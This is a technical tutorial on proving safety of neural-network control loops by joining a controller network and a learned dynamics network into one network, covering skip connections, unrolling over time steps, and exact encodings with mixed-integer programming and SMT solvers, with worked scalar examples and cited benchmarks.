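# Verifying a neural controller and a neural dynamics model as one network

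## Closed loops, learned dynamics models and reachability proofs

Neural network verification means proving that a statement about a neural network holds for every input in a given range, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. When a network steers a machine, people usually want to prove something about the machine, such as that a drone misses the wall or a car keeps its distance. The proof requires both the network that picks the actions and a model of how the machine responds to them. Traditionally that model is a set of physical equations, but it can also be a second neural network trained on recordings of the machine. A verifier can then treat the two networks as one.

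### A cart, a pole and a learned model

Control engineers call the machine the plant and whatever steers it the controller. In a standard teaching example, the plant is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top, and the pole falls over unless the cart keeps moving underneath it. Four numbers describe the plant's state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller takes the state as input and outputs an action, here an acceleration for the cart. The action changes the state, the new state goes back to the controller, and this repeating cycle is called the closed loop.

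*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes such a cart among the twelve benchmarks of a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. The pole is 41 centimetres long and weighs 80 grams, and the controller has a latency of 0.02 seconds. The cart starts anywhere within 10 centimetres of the centre, with the pole up to 0.1 radians from upright and both moving slowly. From 8 to 10 seconds into the run, the cart must stay within 1 millimetre of the centre and the pole within 0.001 radians of upright.

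For this plant the physics is easy to write down. With θ for the pole's angle from upright, ω for its angular velocity, α for its angular acceleration and a for the acceleration of the cart, the pole obeys

I·α = m·l·(g·sin θ − a·cos θ) − μ·ω

where m, l and I are the pole's mass, length and moment of inertia, g is gravity and μ is a friction coefficient. Gravity tips the pole, the moving cart rights it, and friction slows it down. An equation of this kind gives the rate of change at one instant. To learn where the pole will be 0.02 seconds later, one has to integrate it.

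Many plants have no such convenient equation. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*, attribute the limited accuracy of hand-written models to simplifying assumptions, unmodelled effects and the complexity of real surroundings. Robots that handle cloth or heaps of grain are an example. Ai, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *A review of learning-based dynamics models for robotic manipulation*, point out that physics-based models often generalise well but typically need the full state, which cameras may not reveal, and that their simulations are often too slow for real-time control. So engineers record the machine's state, its action and the state that followed, and train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The drawback is that the data is hard to collect, because, as Piccinini and colleagues note, experiments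 on real robots require money, hardware and supervision, and safety limits what one can try.

The result is a dynamics network f, which works in discrete time:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t and u(t) is the action. The network computes the state one fixed interval later directly, without integration, but it does not give the states in between. A proof about such a model therefore covers only the sampled instants and can miss a failure between them. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, do not consider an earlier analysis of an aircraft system totally sound because it checked only a set of discrete instants of a plant that moves continuously.

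Both networks in the loop are usually feedforward networks, which pass a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants and applies a simple function, the activation, to each result. The activation that matters most here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Because the ReLU is linear on each side of zero, a ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the whole network is one linear map plus a constant.

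The controller network, written π, is a function of the same kind and maps the state to an action, u = π(x).

### What a verifier proves

A simulation follows one starting state, but a proof has to cover infinitely many, so the analysis tracks sets of states. The reachable set at time t contains every state the loop can be in after t steps if it starts in a chosen set of initial states. Given a set of unsafe states, such as those where the pole has tipped past 30 degrees, and a number of steps T, the loop has finite-horizon safety if no reachable set from time 0 to time T contains an unsafe state. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call this the avoid property and pair it with a reach property, which requires every trajectory to arrive in a goal set at some step within the horizon.

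A safety proof with a time limit must cover every step up to that limit. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to pass through a field of obstacles. Proving that the drone is clear of all obstacles at step 50 does not rule out a collision at step 30. A proof for 50 steps also does not cover step 51. Guarantees without a time limit need a different argument, usually a set of safe states that the loop can never leave once inside.

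Reachable sets of neural networks have complicated shapes, and computing them exactly often takes too much computation. Most tools instead compute an over-approximation, a simpler set (often a box) that contains the reachable set and may contain more. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set, and the proof is complete. An overlap with the unsafe states is inconclusive, because the loop may never visit the states in the overlap.

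In the spacecraft docking benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, a small craft approaches another and has to respect a speed limit that depends on the distance between them. The team behind CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, ran simulations that looked stable. But the reachable set that CORA computed grew very large over time, and after 95 seconds the tool had neither proved nor disproved that the craft obeys the limit.

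A verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or return "unknown" because its bounds were too loose or time ran out. A counterexample is a concrete starting state from which the loop reaches an unsafe state. On the same competition's double pendulum, CORA refuted the property for one controller and returned "unknown" for another.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Over-approximation alone gives soundness without completeness. Verifiers can achieve both for ReLU networks. PyRAT, a tool from the French research agency CEA, is sound and complete on them, according to its developers' entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. However, verifying a ReLU network is an NP-complete problem, and every known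 method can take impractically long on the hardest instances.

Practitioners give soundness more weight than completeness. In the contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a correct proof or refutation earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one that claimed a violation had to produce its counterexample, which the organisers checked by running the network on it. A proof has no such quick test, so trust in it depends heavily on the soundness of the tool that produced it.

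### Why checking the controller alone is not enough

Much of the field's effort has gone into open-loop verification, which examines a network by itself and checks that its output stays within a given range for all inputs in a given range. For the cart, one might prove that the controller pushes right whenever the pole leans right. This doesn't prove that the system is safe, because the safety of an action depends on the state in which it happens and on how the plant responds. Whether the push is strong enough depends on the pole's length and how fast the pole is already falling, and neither fact is in the controller. The same push that rescues the pole at the centre of the track sends the cart off the end when the cart is already near the edge.

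One way to verify a system is to work out which input-output rules would together make it safe, then check that they hold. Aviation standards do roughly this, breaking requirements for the aircraft down into requirements for each component. Clavière and colleagues argue that the method fails for neural networks because usually nobody can write down a full specification of what the network should do. The desired behaviour is specified only at the points covered by the training examples.

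The best-known demonstration concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers compressed a large table of turn advisories into 45 small ReLU networks, which became a common test case for open-loop tools. A typical property to check is that the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks in a closed loop with a simple model of flight. They made every assumption in the system's favour: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, their search usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commands a turn that brings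 it back.

Simulation would probably have missed the worst of these cases. Bak and Tran ran random simulations in batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch produced about 17 collisions on average, all with the protected aircraft flying at no more than 452 feet per second, while their own method found a collision at 882. With the aircraft also closing vertically, a hundred batches produced about seven collisions in total. Clavière and colleagues point out that searching for failures can show that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe. A closed-loop analysis can show either. Bak and Tran proved in 32 minutes that a version of the system that rounds the state before passing it to the networks has no collisions for aircraft flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second.

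Feedback also makes proofs harder. Everett (2021) explains in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that the controller's output influences its own input at the next step, so any looseness in the bounds on that output enlarges the computed set of next states. An over-approximation that is adequate for one pass through the network can become too loose to be useful after twenty.

### Two routes to a closed-loop proof

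The usual way to analyse the loop is to treat the controller and the plant separately. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, bound the set of outputs the controller can produce, use it to estimate the reachable set of the whole system, and check that set against the unsafe regions. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) describes one round of the procedure. A network verification tool finds all actions the controller might choose in a small cell of states. The plant's equations then give every state that can follow from any state in the cell combined with any of those actions, optionally with a margin for modelling error. The next round starts from these resulting states.

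Allowing any state to be combined with any action in the controller's output range can make the bounds far too loose. For example, if a one-dimensional plant has next state x + u and its controller is u = −x/2, the state halves at every step. When x starts between −1 and 1, u lies between −1/2 and 1/2. A verifier that uses only these two ranges must allow for x = 1 with u = 1/2, a pair that never occurs, so it bounds the next state between −1.5 and 1.5, when the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps the bound is about ±58, while the true states lie within ±0.001. Cutting the starting interval into ten cells tightens the bound after one step to ±0.6, but at the same resolution each additional state dimension multiplies the number of cells by ten.

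Current tools of this type pass on more than a range of possible actions. CROWN-Reach, one of the four entrants in Sasaki and colleagues' competition, bounds the controller by linear functions of the state and combines these symbolically with Taylor models of the plant, which are polynomials with an error margin. This preserves much of the information about how the action depends on the state. As Akinwande and colleagues observe, the approach still has to reconcile mathematics suited to networks with mathematics suited to differential equations.

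The practice of analysing the plant and controller as a single system predates learned dynamics. Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, substituted a network controller into the differential equations of a simple car and reasoned about the combined system. When the dynamics model is also a network, the combined system is itself a network. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop as g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where f may be a learned network, and pass g to a verifier also used on image classifiers. In the toy example, the verifier would receive x − x/2 as one expression and simplify it to x/2 without losing precision. Activations prevent such clean cancellation in real networks, but the problem given to the verifier no longer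 includes impossible pairs of state and control input.

This is possible because the model uses discrete time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) notes that modern network verifiers scale to large networks but were mainly designed for static questions and do not naturally handle continuous time. With a discrete-time dynamics network, a question about T steps of the loop becomes a static question about a deeper network. However, the verifier must take f as given. Wu and colleagues explicitly assume that the plant is a ReLU network fully known to the verifier. The resulting theorem applies to that learned model and does not establish how closely the model matches the machine.

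## Joining the controller and the dynamics model into one network

Substituting the controller network π into the dynamics network f gives the step network

g(x) = f(x, π(x))

whose only input is the current state. It needs no training of its own. It consists of the layers of π and f with their existing weights, and the only work lies in connecting them.

Suppose each network has one hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLUs between its input and its output. The controller computes

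h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

u = W₂h + b₂

and the dynamics network computes

k = ReLU(Vₓx + Vᵤu + c₁)

x′ = V₂k + c₂

Here x′ is the next state, W and V are weight matrices, and b and c are lists of constants. Vₓ holds the weights that f applies to the state, and Vᵤ those it applies to the action. Replacing u by its formula gives

k = ReLU(Vₓx + VᵤW₂h + Vᵤb₂ + c₁)

There is no activation between the controller's output and the first layer of f, so the two matrices there multiply into a single matrix, VᵤW₂. The action therefore no longer appears explicitly, and the step network has two hidden layers, h followed by k.

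However, k depends on x as well as on h, so the network needs a skip connection that carries the state around the controller's layers. Practically every control loop has one. For example, a cart's next position depends on its current position as well as on the push.

### Carrying the state past the controller

Some verifiers can handle the bypass directly. α,β-CROWN, the tool that Li and colleagues describe, represents a function as a computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation and each edge passes a result to another node. The bypass is then a second outgoing edge from the node for x. Users write the loop as ordinary code in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks.

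Other tools accept only a plain chain, in which each layer sees nothing but the layer before it. Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, convert the loop into a chain with the identity

x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For x = 3 the right-hand side is 3 − 0, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3. Two extra neurons per state variable, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), sit beside the controller's first hidden layer and hold the state. Neither is ever negative, so later ReLUs leave them unchanged, and they can travel through as many layers as the controller has. With one hidden layer in each network, the chain is

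[p; q; h] = ReLU([I; −I; W₁]x + [0; 0; b₁])

k = ReLU([Vₓ, −Vₓ, VᵤW₂][p; q; h] + Vᵤb₂ + c₁)

where I is the identity matrix and semicolons stack blocks on top of each other. The plant that Entesari and Fazlyab study is affine, x′ = Ax + Bu + e, so their chain ends with the matrix [A, −A, B] and the constant e. With a dynamics network, the chain goes on through the layers of f.

The identity is exact, but for a state with n variables it adds 2n neurons to every hidden layer of the controller, and a tool that bounds each ReLU separately can lose precision on them. For x between −1 and 1, the usual straight-line bounds allow both p and q to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.5 when x = 0, so the recovered state could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. If the state has a guaranteed lower limit ℓ, ReLU(x − ℓ) + ℓ can be used instead, with only one neuron per variable. It equals x everywhere above ℓ, and the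 ReLU never switches between its two pieces. After the first step, though, the limit must come from a bound the verifier has already proved.

### A loop with one state variable

A loop small enough to work by hand shows what joining the networks gains. The controller is

π(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x)

and the dynamics network adds the action to the state and halves the result if it is positive:

s = x + u

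f(x, u) = s − 0.5·ReLU(s)

If x is positive, the action is −0.5x, so s = 0.5x and the step network outputs g(x) = 0.25x. If x is negative, the action is 0, so s = x and g(x) = x. When x starts in [−1, 1], the exact range of the next state is therefore [−1, 0.25].

Suppose a verifier analyzes the controller first and passes on only the range of its output. For x in [−1, 1], the exact range of the action u is [−0.5, 0]. Adding the ranges of x and u puts s in [−1.5, 1], and applying f gives a next state in [−1.5, 0.5]. This interval has width 2, while the true width is 1.25.

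The excess comes entirely from ignoring that u depends on x. The loop could reach −1.5 only if x = −1 and u = −0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 only at x = 1. It could reach 0.5 only if x = 1 and u = 0, but the controller outputs −0.5 at x = 1. Repeating the calculation from the enlarged interval gives [−1.75, 0.25] after two steps, while the exact range is [−1, 0.0625].

Joining the networks makes the dependence available to the verifier, but the verifier still has to use it. Applying plain interval arithmetic to the graph of g one node at a time gives [−2, 1], which is worse than before. It treats x and u as independent when it adds them, and then does the same with s and ReLU(s).

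The way one writes g matters too. As a plain chain, the same function is

p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(−x)

r = ReLU(0.5p − q), t = ReLU(−0.5p + q)

g(x) = 0.5r − t

The controller's only neuron coincides with p, so the joined network needs no separate neuron for it. Interval arithmetic gives exactly [−1, 0.25] on this chain because multiplying out the matrices has already combined x and u. It is rarely this exact on larger networks, so verifiers need better methods there.

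The same loss appears in realistic systems. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. They divided the possible positions and headings into a grid of 128 × 128 cells and computed which cells the aircraft could reach from one starting cell. After one control step, bounding the steering command first and then applying the equations of motion gave 18 cells, while composing the networks with the equations gave 13. The composed analysis also replaced boxes with more flexible shapes for the computed sets, which accounts for part of the improvement.

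The dependence between state and control can be kept without a single network. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) compute the set of all pairs (x, π(x)) and combine it with a linear plant. This keeps the dependence because the set matches each state only with the controller's output for that state. When the plant is also a network, composing it with the controller does the same without a separate representation of the pairs.

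### What else belongs in the step network

Real loops contain more than π and f, and most of the additions are easy to write as network layers.

Many dynamics networks predict the change in the state, so the next state is x + Δ(x, u). The state changes little over a fiftieth of a second, so the network has to learn only a small difference. One of Li and colleagues' code examples computes the next state as x + 0.1·NN(x), where NN has two hidden layers of 16 ReLUs. The addition creates another skip connection, from the state directly to the output, so a plain chain must carry x through the layers of f as well.

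Actuators have limits. If the controller requests an acceleration of 3 and the motor can supply only 1, the plant receives 1. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020), in *Reach-SDP*, write this clipping exactly as two more ReLU layers:

v = ReLU(π(x) − u_min) + u_min

u = u_max − ReLU(u_max − v)

The upper line raises any value below the minimum to the minimum, and the lower line reduces any value above the maximum to the maximum. With limits of −1 and 1, a request for 3 gives v = 3 and then u = 1 − ReLU(1 − 3) = 1 − 0 = 1. A request for −5 gives v = −1 and then u = 1 − ReLU(1 + 1) = 1 − 2 = −1.

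Engineers usually train networks on scaled data, subtracting a mean m from each variable and dividing by a spread d. Because this scaling is affine, it can be merged into the first layer. Dividing each column of the first weight matrix by the matching d and adjusting the biases gives a network that accepts physical units. The conversion of outputs back to physical units can be merged into the last layer in the same way. The controller and the dynamics network often have different scaling constants, so each needs its own conversion before the two can be joined. When the starting set is a linear image of a box, x = Gz, Entesari and Fazlyab similarly multiply G into the first layer.

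Some controllers receive a measurement instead of the state. If an observation network o predicts the measurement from the state, the loop becomes g(x) = f(x, π(o(x))). For cameras, o can be an image generator. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) places such a generator in front of the controller, so the combined network takes a few state variables instead of an image. In the taxiing example of Cai and colleagues, the generator also takes two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that change how the scene looks. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce from those inputs, but a real camera may record images outside that set.

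Those two numbers are extra inputs to the step network, and disturbances such as wind or sensor noise enter in the same way. Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, model a cart and pole as

x′ = Ax + Bu + Δ(x, u) + w

where A and B give a linear approximation of the physics, Δ is a network with 50 hidden neurons, and each entry of the disturbance w lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The controller has 100 hidden neurons. The verifier treats w like the state, as an input with a given range, and a proof has to hold for every value in that range.

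### Copying the step network

Feeding the output of g back into g gives the unrolled network:

x₁ = g(x₀), x₂ = g(x₁), …, x_T = g(x_{T−1})

In the scalar example, T copies leave a negative state unchanged and divide a positive one by 4 to the power T.

The verifier must compute separate bounds for the neurons in each copy, even though all the copies have the same weights. Each copy receives different inputs, so a neuron that is always zero at step 1 may be active at step 7. The cart-pole model of Chen and colleagues has 150 hidden neurons per step, or 450 over three steps.

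The number of inputs also grows. Akinwande and colleagues give the unrolled graph a separate disturbance input for every step, so that a disturbance such as wind can change from one step to the next. The cart and pole has four initial state variables and four disturbances per step, so three steps require 16 inputs. An unknown that stays constant, such as the weight of a load, should be one input feeding every copy. Using a separate input at each step is still sound, but the verifier then also has to cover loads that change weight during the run.

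A safety proof has to cover every step, so the unrolled network must also output the intermediate states. Suppose the scalar loop starts between 0.8 and 1, and the states from 0.2 to 0.3 are unsafe. After one step the state lies between 0.2 and 0.25, entirely inside the unsafe region, but after two steps it lies between 0.05 and 0.0625, outside it. If the network output only x₂, verification would miss the failure. Cai and colleagues analyse several steps at a time, so they also compute the reachable set for each intermediate step.

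In a computation graph, keeping x₁ to x_T as outputs costs almost nothing, since the nodes already exist. A plain chain has to carry every earlier state to the end through extra neurons, or else the user has to verify T networks of increasing length. Another option is to carry a single number, the smallest safety margin so far. If a is the smallest margin up to the previous step and b is the margin now, the update is

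min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

and the loop is safe if the final number is always positive.

A reach property can also require intermediate states, because different starting states may reach the goal set at different steps, and there may be no single step at which all of them are in it. Analysing the unrolled network in one pass or advancing one step at a time is a separate choice, and both approaches use the same g.

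### An early example with both networks

In *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018) took a plant network as given, trained a controller for it and verified the two together. They worked with seven nonlinear systems from the literature, each with two to four state variables. The plant networks were trained only on simulations of the systems' differential equations.

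Dutta and colleagues used the unrolled network first to train the controller and then for verification. They connected several copies of the controller and the plant network, ran the chain from sampled starting states, and computed a cost that penalised large actions and states far from a target. They then adjusted the controller's weights by gradient descent through the whole chain, keeping the plant network fixed.

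For verification, Dutta and colleagues enclosed the reachable states in template polyhedra. A template is a fixed list of linear expressions, such as x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and they computed a lower and an upper limit for each. Their range tool, Sherlock, finds the limits by alternating two searches. It follows gradients to a state where the expression is large, then uses an integer program to check whether the expression exceeds that value by more than a small tolerance in any state. If it does not, the value plus the tolerance is a proven upper limit. Both networks are constraints in the same problem, so the search includes only the action that the controller would take in each state.

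Dutta and colleagues proved that the loops reach a target set around the origin and that this set is stable. The table gives the size of each joined network and the times on a 24-core server. "Steps per query" is the number of copies of the step network that Sherlock analysed at once.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | Steps per query (reaching) | Time (reaching) | Steps per query (stability) | Time (stability) |
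|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 269 | 1 | 7.5 s | 2 | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 421 | 2 | 2 min 25 s | 2 | 1 min 3 s |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 778 | 2 | 2 min 33 s | 5 | 3 min 10 s |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 478 | 1 | 48 s | 3 | 18 s |
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 425 | 5 | 63 min 6 s | 16 | 111 min 45 s |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 762 | 2 | 16 min 25 s | 4 | 9 min 19 s |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 731 | 3 | 19 min 42 s | 8 | 22 min 1 s |

The slowest system has one of the smaller networks, but its queries covered the most steps. The layer sizes may also show how the combined network carried the state past the controller. The first hidden layer has 52 neurons in system 1, which has two state variables, and 104 in system 7, which has four. These sizes would fit 50 and 100 controller neurons plus one neuron to carry each state variable, although the paper does not explain them.

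A later paper on the tool Sherlock, by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, includes timings on networks that appear to be unrolled copies of these systems. It does not identify them as such, but the sizes match exactly. System 6 has 762 hidden neurons, and four of the test networks have 1,527, 2,292, 3,057 and 3,822, the totals for two to five copies joined by layers of three neurons. On a single core, Sherlock took 38 seconds for one copy, 56 seconds for two, 8 minutes for three, 67 minutes for four and almost 6 hours for five. The neuron count alone is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since a network of 6,845 neurons, which matches sixteen copies of system 5, took under four minutes.

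By its developers' own account, the 2018 method handled only reachability and stability, used linear templates, and did not turn failed proofs into new training examples for the controller. Around the same time, *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, by Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, studied ReLU agents acting in an environment for anywhere from one step to arbitrarily many. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Policies for Nonlinear Systems* (2021) groups both projects with work that assumes piecewise-linear dynamics or approximates the real dynamics without bounding them from either side.

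### Matching the file to the deployed loop

A verifier proves a statement about the network file it reads, and that file can differ from the control loop in use even when all the weights are correct. The controller part of the network should match the software on the machine, and the dynamics part should match the trained model.

Code outside the networks is an obvious source of differences. Clavière and colleagues analyse a version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system that has five networks, one for each possible advisory, and runs only one of them at each control step. A pre-processing stage converts the other aircraft's position from x and y coordinates into a distance and an angle, and a post-processing stage follows the network. Exporting only the five networks would omit both stages and the code that selects a network. An export can also omit scaling constants, clipping limits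 and the order or units of the state variables. The exported file should not include features that operate only during training, such as random exploration noise.

Timing also needs checking. In Cai and colleagues' taxiing example, the controller runs once per second, while the equations of motion update every 0.05 seconds. One control period therefore consists of one copy of the controller followed by twenty dynamics updates, all using the same action. Joining the controller to a single update would model an aircraft whose controller chooses a steering action twenty times as often. If an action takes effect one step late, the state must include the previous action.

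A practical test is to run the file and the original code from the same starting states over the whole horizon and compare every action and intermediate state. Some of the runs should push the actuators to their limits, because a missing clipping layer changes the results only when a requested action is out of range. Small discrepancies may come from rounding, particularly if the machine runs the controller at lower numerical precision than the verifier assumes. These discrepancies may invalidate a proof with a very small safety margin, so the margin should allow for the rounding error, or the step network should include it as a bounded disturbance.

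## Exact encodings with integer programming and SMT solvers

In a piecewise-linear loop, the controller and the dynamics model both consist only of linear maps and ReLU-like pieces. A verifier can describe every trajectory exactly, rather than over-approximate it, using linear constraints and one either-or choice per ReLU. Integer programming represents each choice as a variable that must equal 0 or 1. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers represent it as a logical "or" between two sets of constraints.

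### One binary variable per ReLU

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be integers. A linear program can't represent a ReLU exactly because its graph bends at zero, but a MILP can, using one binary variable to choose between the graph's two straight pieces.

Suppose y = max(0, x), and the input x always lies between the pre-activation bounds ℓ and u, with ℓ below zero and u above it. (In formulas about one neuron, u is this upper bound and not the action.) The encoding is

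y ≥ 0

y ≥ x

y ≤ x − ℓ(1 − μ)

y ≤ uμ

μ ∈ {0, 1}

If μ = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x gives y = x. Because y ≥ 0, x must then be zero or positive. The fourth line becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway. If μ = 0, the fourth line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x means x must be zero or negative. The third line becomes y ≤ x − ℓ, which holds because x is never below ℓ. This is the big-M method, named after the large constant M that often replaces −ℓ and u.

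### The scalar loop as an integer program

The scalar loop from the previous section has the controller −0.5·ReLU(x) and a dynamics network that adds the action to the state and halves the result if it is positive. Let p be the output of the controller's ReLU, s the sum of state and action, and r the output of the ReLU in the dynamics network. One step from a state between −1 and 1 is

−1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1

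p ≥ 0, p ≥ x₀, p ≤ x₀ + (1 − μ), p ≤ μ

s = x₀ − 0.5p

r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, r ≤ s + 1.5(1 − ν), r ≤ ν

x₁ = s − 0.5r

with μ and ν binary. The limits −1.5 and 1 for s are the interval bounds from the previous section. The program has five continuous variables (x₀, p, s, r and x₁) and two binaries.

The two binaries allow four combinations. Setting μ = ν = 1 selects the step network's positive piece, x₁ = 0.25x₀, and μ = ν = 0 selects its negative piece, x₁ = x₀. The two mixed combinations are feasible only at x₀ = 0. Maximising x₁ therefore gives 0.25 and minimising it gives −1, which matches the exact range worked out by hand.

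A second step adds another copy of the constraints, with x₁ as its input and new variables for everything else. The two-step encoding has nine continuous variables and four binary variables, and an encoding of T steps has 4T + 1 continuous and 2T binary variables. Minimising and maximising x₂ under these constraints gives its exact range, [−1, 0.0625].

A safety check adds the unsafe set as a further constraint and searches for any solution. If states of 0.05 and above are unsafe at step 2, the solver can return x₀ = 1, x₁ = 0.25, x₂ = 0.0625, with actions −0.5 and −0.125. This is a complete unsafe trajectory that an engineer can replay. If the unsafe states begin at 0.07, the constraints have no solution, which proves the property for step 2. MILP solvers don't accept strict inequalities, so the unsafe set has to include its boundary.

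### Branch-and-bound

Over T steps, this small loop allows 4 to the power T combinations of binaries, and a solver can't try them all for a realistic network. Branch-and-bound avoids trying most of them. The solver first lets every binary take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program called the relaxation. The relaxation allows every real trajectory and some impossible ones, so its optimum is a bound on the true optimum.

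The relaxation gives −1.1 as the smallest x₁ in the scalar loop. At this solution x₀ = −1, p = 0 and s = −1, so r should be zero, but the fractional value ν = 0.2 allows r = 0.2. The solver then branches on ν. Setting ν = 0 forces r to zero and gives a minimum of −1, which a real trajectory attains. Setting ν = 1 forces r = s ≥ 0, so x₁ can't be negative. The minimum is therefore −1, and the solver finds it without branching on μ.

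On larger problems, this produces a tree of cases. The solver drops a branch when its relaxation has no solution, or when its bound shows that the branch can't improve on the best solution so far. Bounds also let many safety queries end early. If the only question is whether the state can fall below −1.2, the first bound of −1.1 proves that it can't, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

### Bounds from one step to the next

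The relaxation gave −1.1 because the bounds on s were too loose. Maximising and minimising s, using only the constraints on x₀ and p, shows that s lies between −1 and 0.5. With these limits in place of −1.5 and 1, the last ReLU constraints become r ≤ s + (1 − ν) and r ≤ 0.5ν. At s = −1 they prevent r from being positive, and the relaxation gives exactly −1.

Bounds can also remove binary variables. If x₀ starts between 0.8 and 1, interval arithmetic puts s between 0.3 and 0.6, so both ReLUs stay active. The solver can replace each ReLU with its input, and the step becomes a linear program.

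In an unrolled network, the computed range of x₁ gives the pre-activation bounds for the second copy, the range of x₂ gives those for the third, and so on. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) carry bounds through the networks with symbolic intervals, which track how each neuron depends on the input, and through the plant with ordinary interval arithmetic. As the bounds loosen over the steps, more ReLUs need a binary variable, and the relaxation of each binary is weaker. Loose bounds only slow the solver, but the bounds must contain every reachable value, because cutting off real trajectories would invalidate a proof.

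Better inequalities can tighten the relaxation even when the bounds stay the same. The usual encoding treats the weighted sum entering a ReLU as a single number and ignores which inputs produced it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives the example y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows 0.25. The paper derives the strongest set of linear inequalities for one ReLU with one binary variable. The number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but a single pass over the inputs finds the one that a given fractional solution violates most, so the solver can add them as needed.

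For the second ReLU of the scalar loop, one of these inequalities is r ≤ x₀ + 1 − ν. It holds for both values of ν but rules out the fractional solution above, where r = 0.2 and x₀ + 1 − ν = −0.2. It brings the relaxation to −1 even with the loose bounds on s.

Anderson and colleagues tested their inequalities on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The average solving time over 100 queries fell from 1,233 seconds to 174. With the standard encoding, the solver hit the 30-minute limit on 79 of the queries, even though it was adding its own general-purpose inequalities. The sevenfold gain may not carry over to control loops, where a ReLU usually has far fewer inputs than in an image classifier.

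### SMT solvers and lazy case splitting

An SMT solver can treat a ReLU with input x and output y as a choice between two sets of constraints: either x ≤ 0 and y = 0, or x ≥ 0 and y = x. Trying every combination of these choices is impractical for large networks, because the number of combinations doubles with each ReLU. Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, therefore delays the choice. It gives each ReLU separate variables for its input and output and at first ignores the link between them. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, finds values that satisfy the remaining constraints. Reluplex then looks for ReLUs whose input and output values don't match and repairs them one at a time by changing either value. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only if repeated repairs of that ReLU fail.

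A solver can answer some queries without splitting. In the scalar loop, x₁ = x₀ − 0.5p − 0.5r, and neither p nor r is ever negative, so x₁ can't exceed x₀. The linear constraints alone are therefore enough to prove that x₁ never reaches 1.1.

Checking whether x₁ can be −1.05 or less takes more work. The simplex method might find x₀ = −1, s = −1 and r = 0.1. Repairing r to 0 raises x₁ to −1, which is too high. Raising p to 0.1 brings x₁ back to −1.05, but then p no longer matches x₀. After enough failed repairs, the solver splits on the second ReLU. If s ≥ 0, then x₁ = 0.5s, which is not negative. If s ≤ 0, then r = 0 and x₁ = s, and the solver has to split on the first ReLU as well. If x₀ ≤ 0, then x₁ = x₀, which is at least −1. If x₀ ≥ 0, then x₁ = s = 0.5x₀, which can't be −1.05 or less. Every case fails, so x₁ can't be −1.05 or less.

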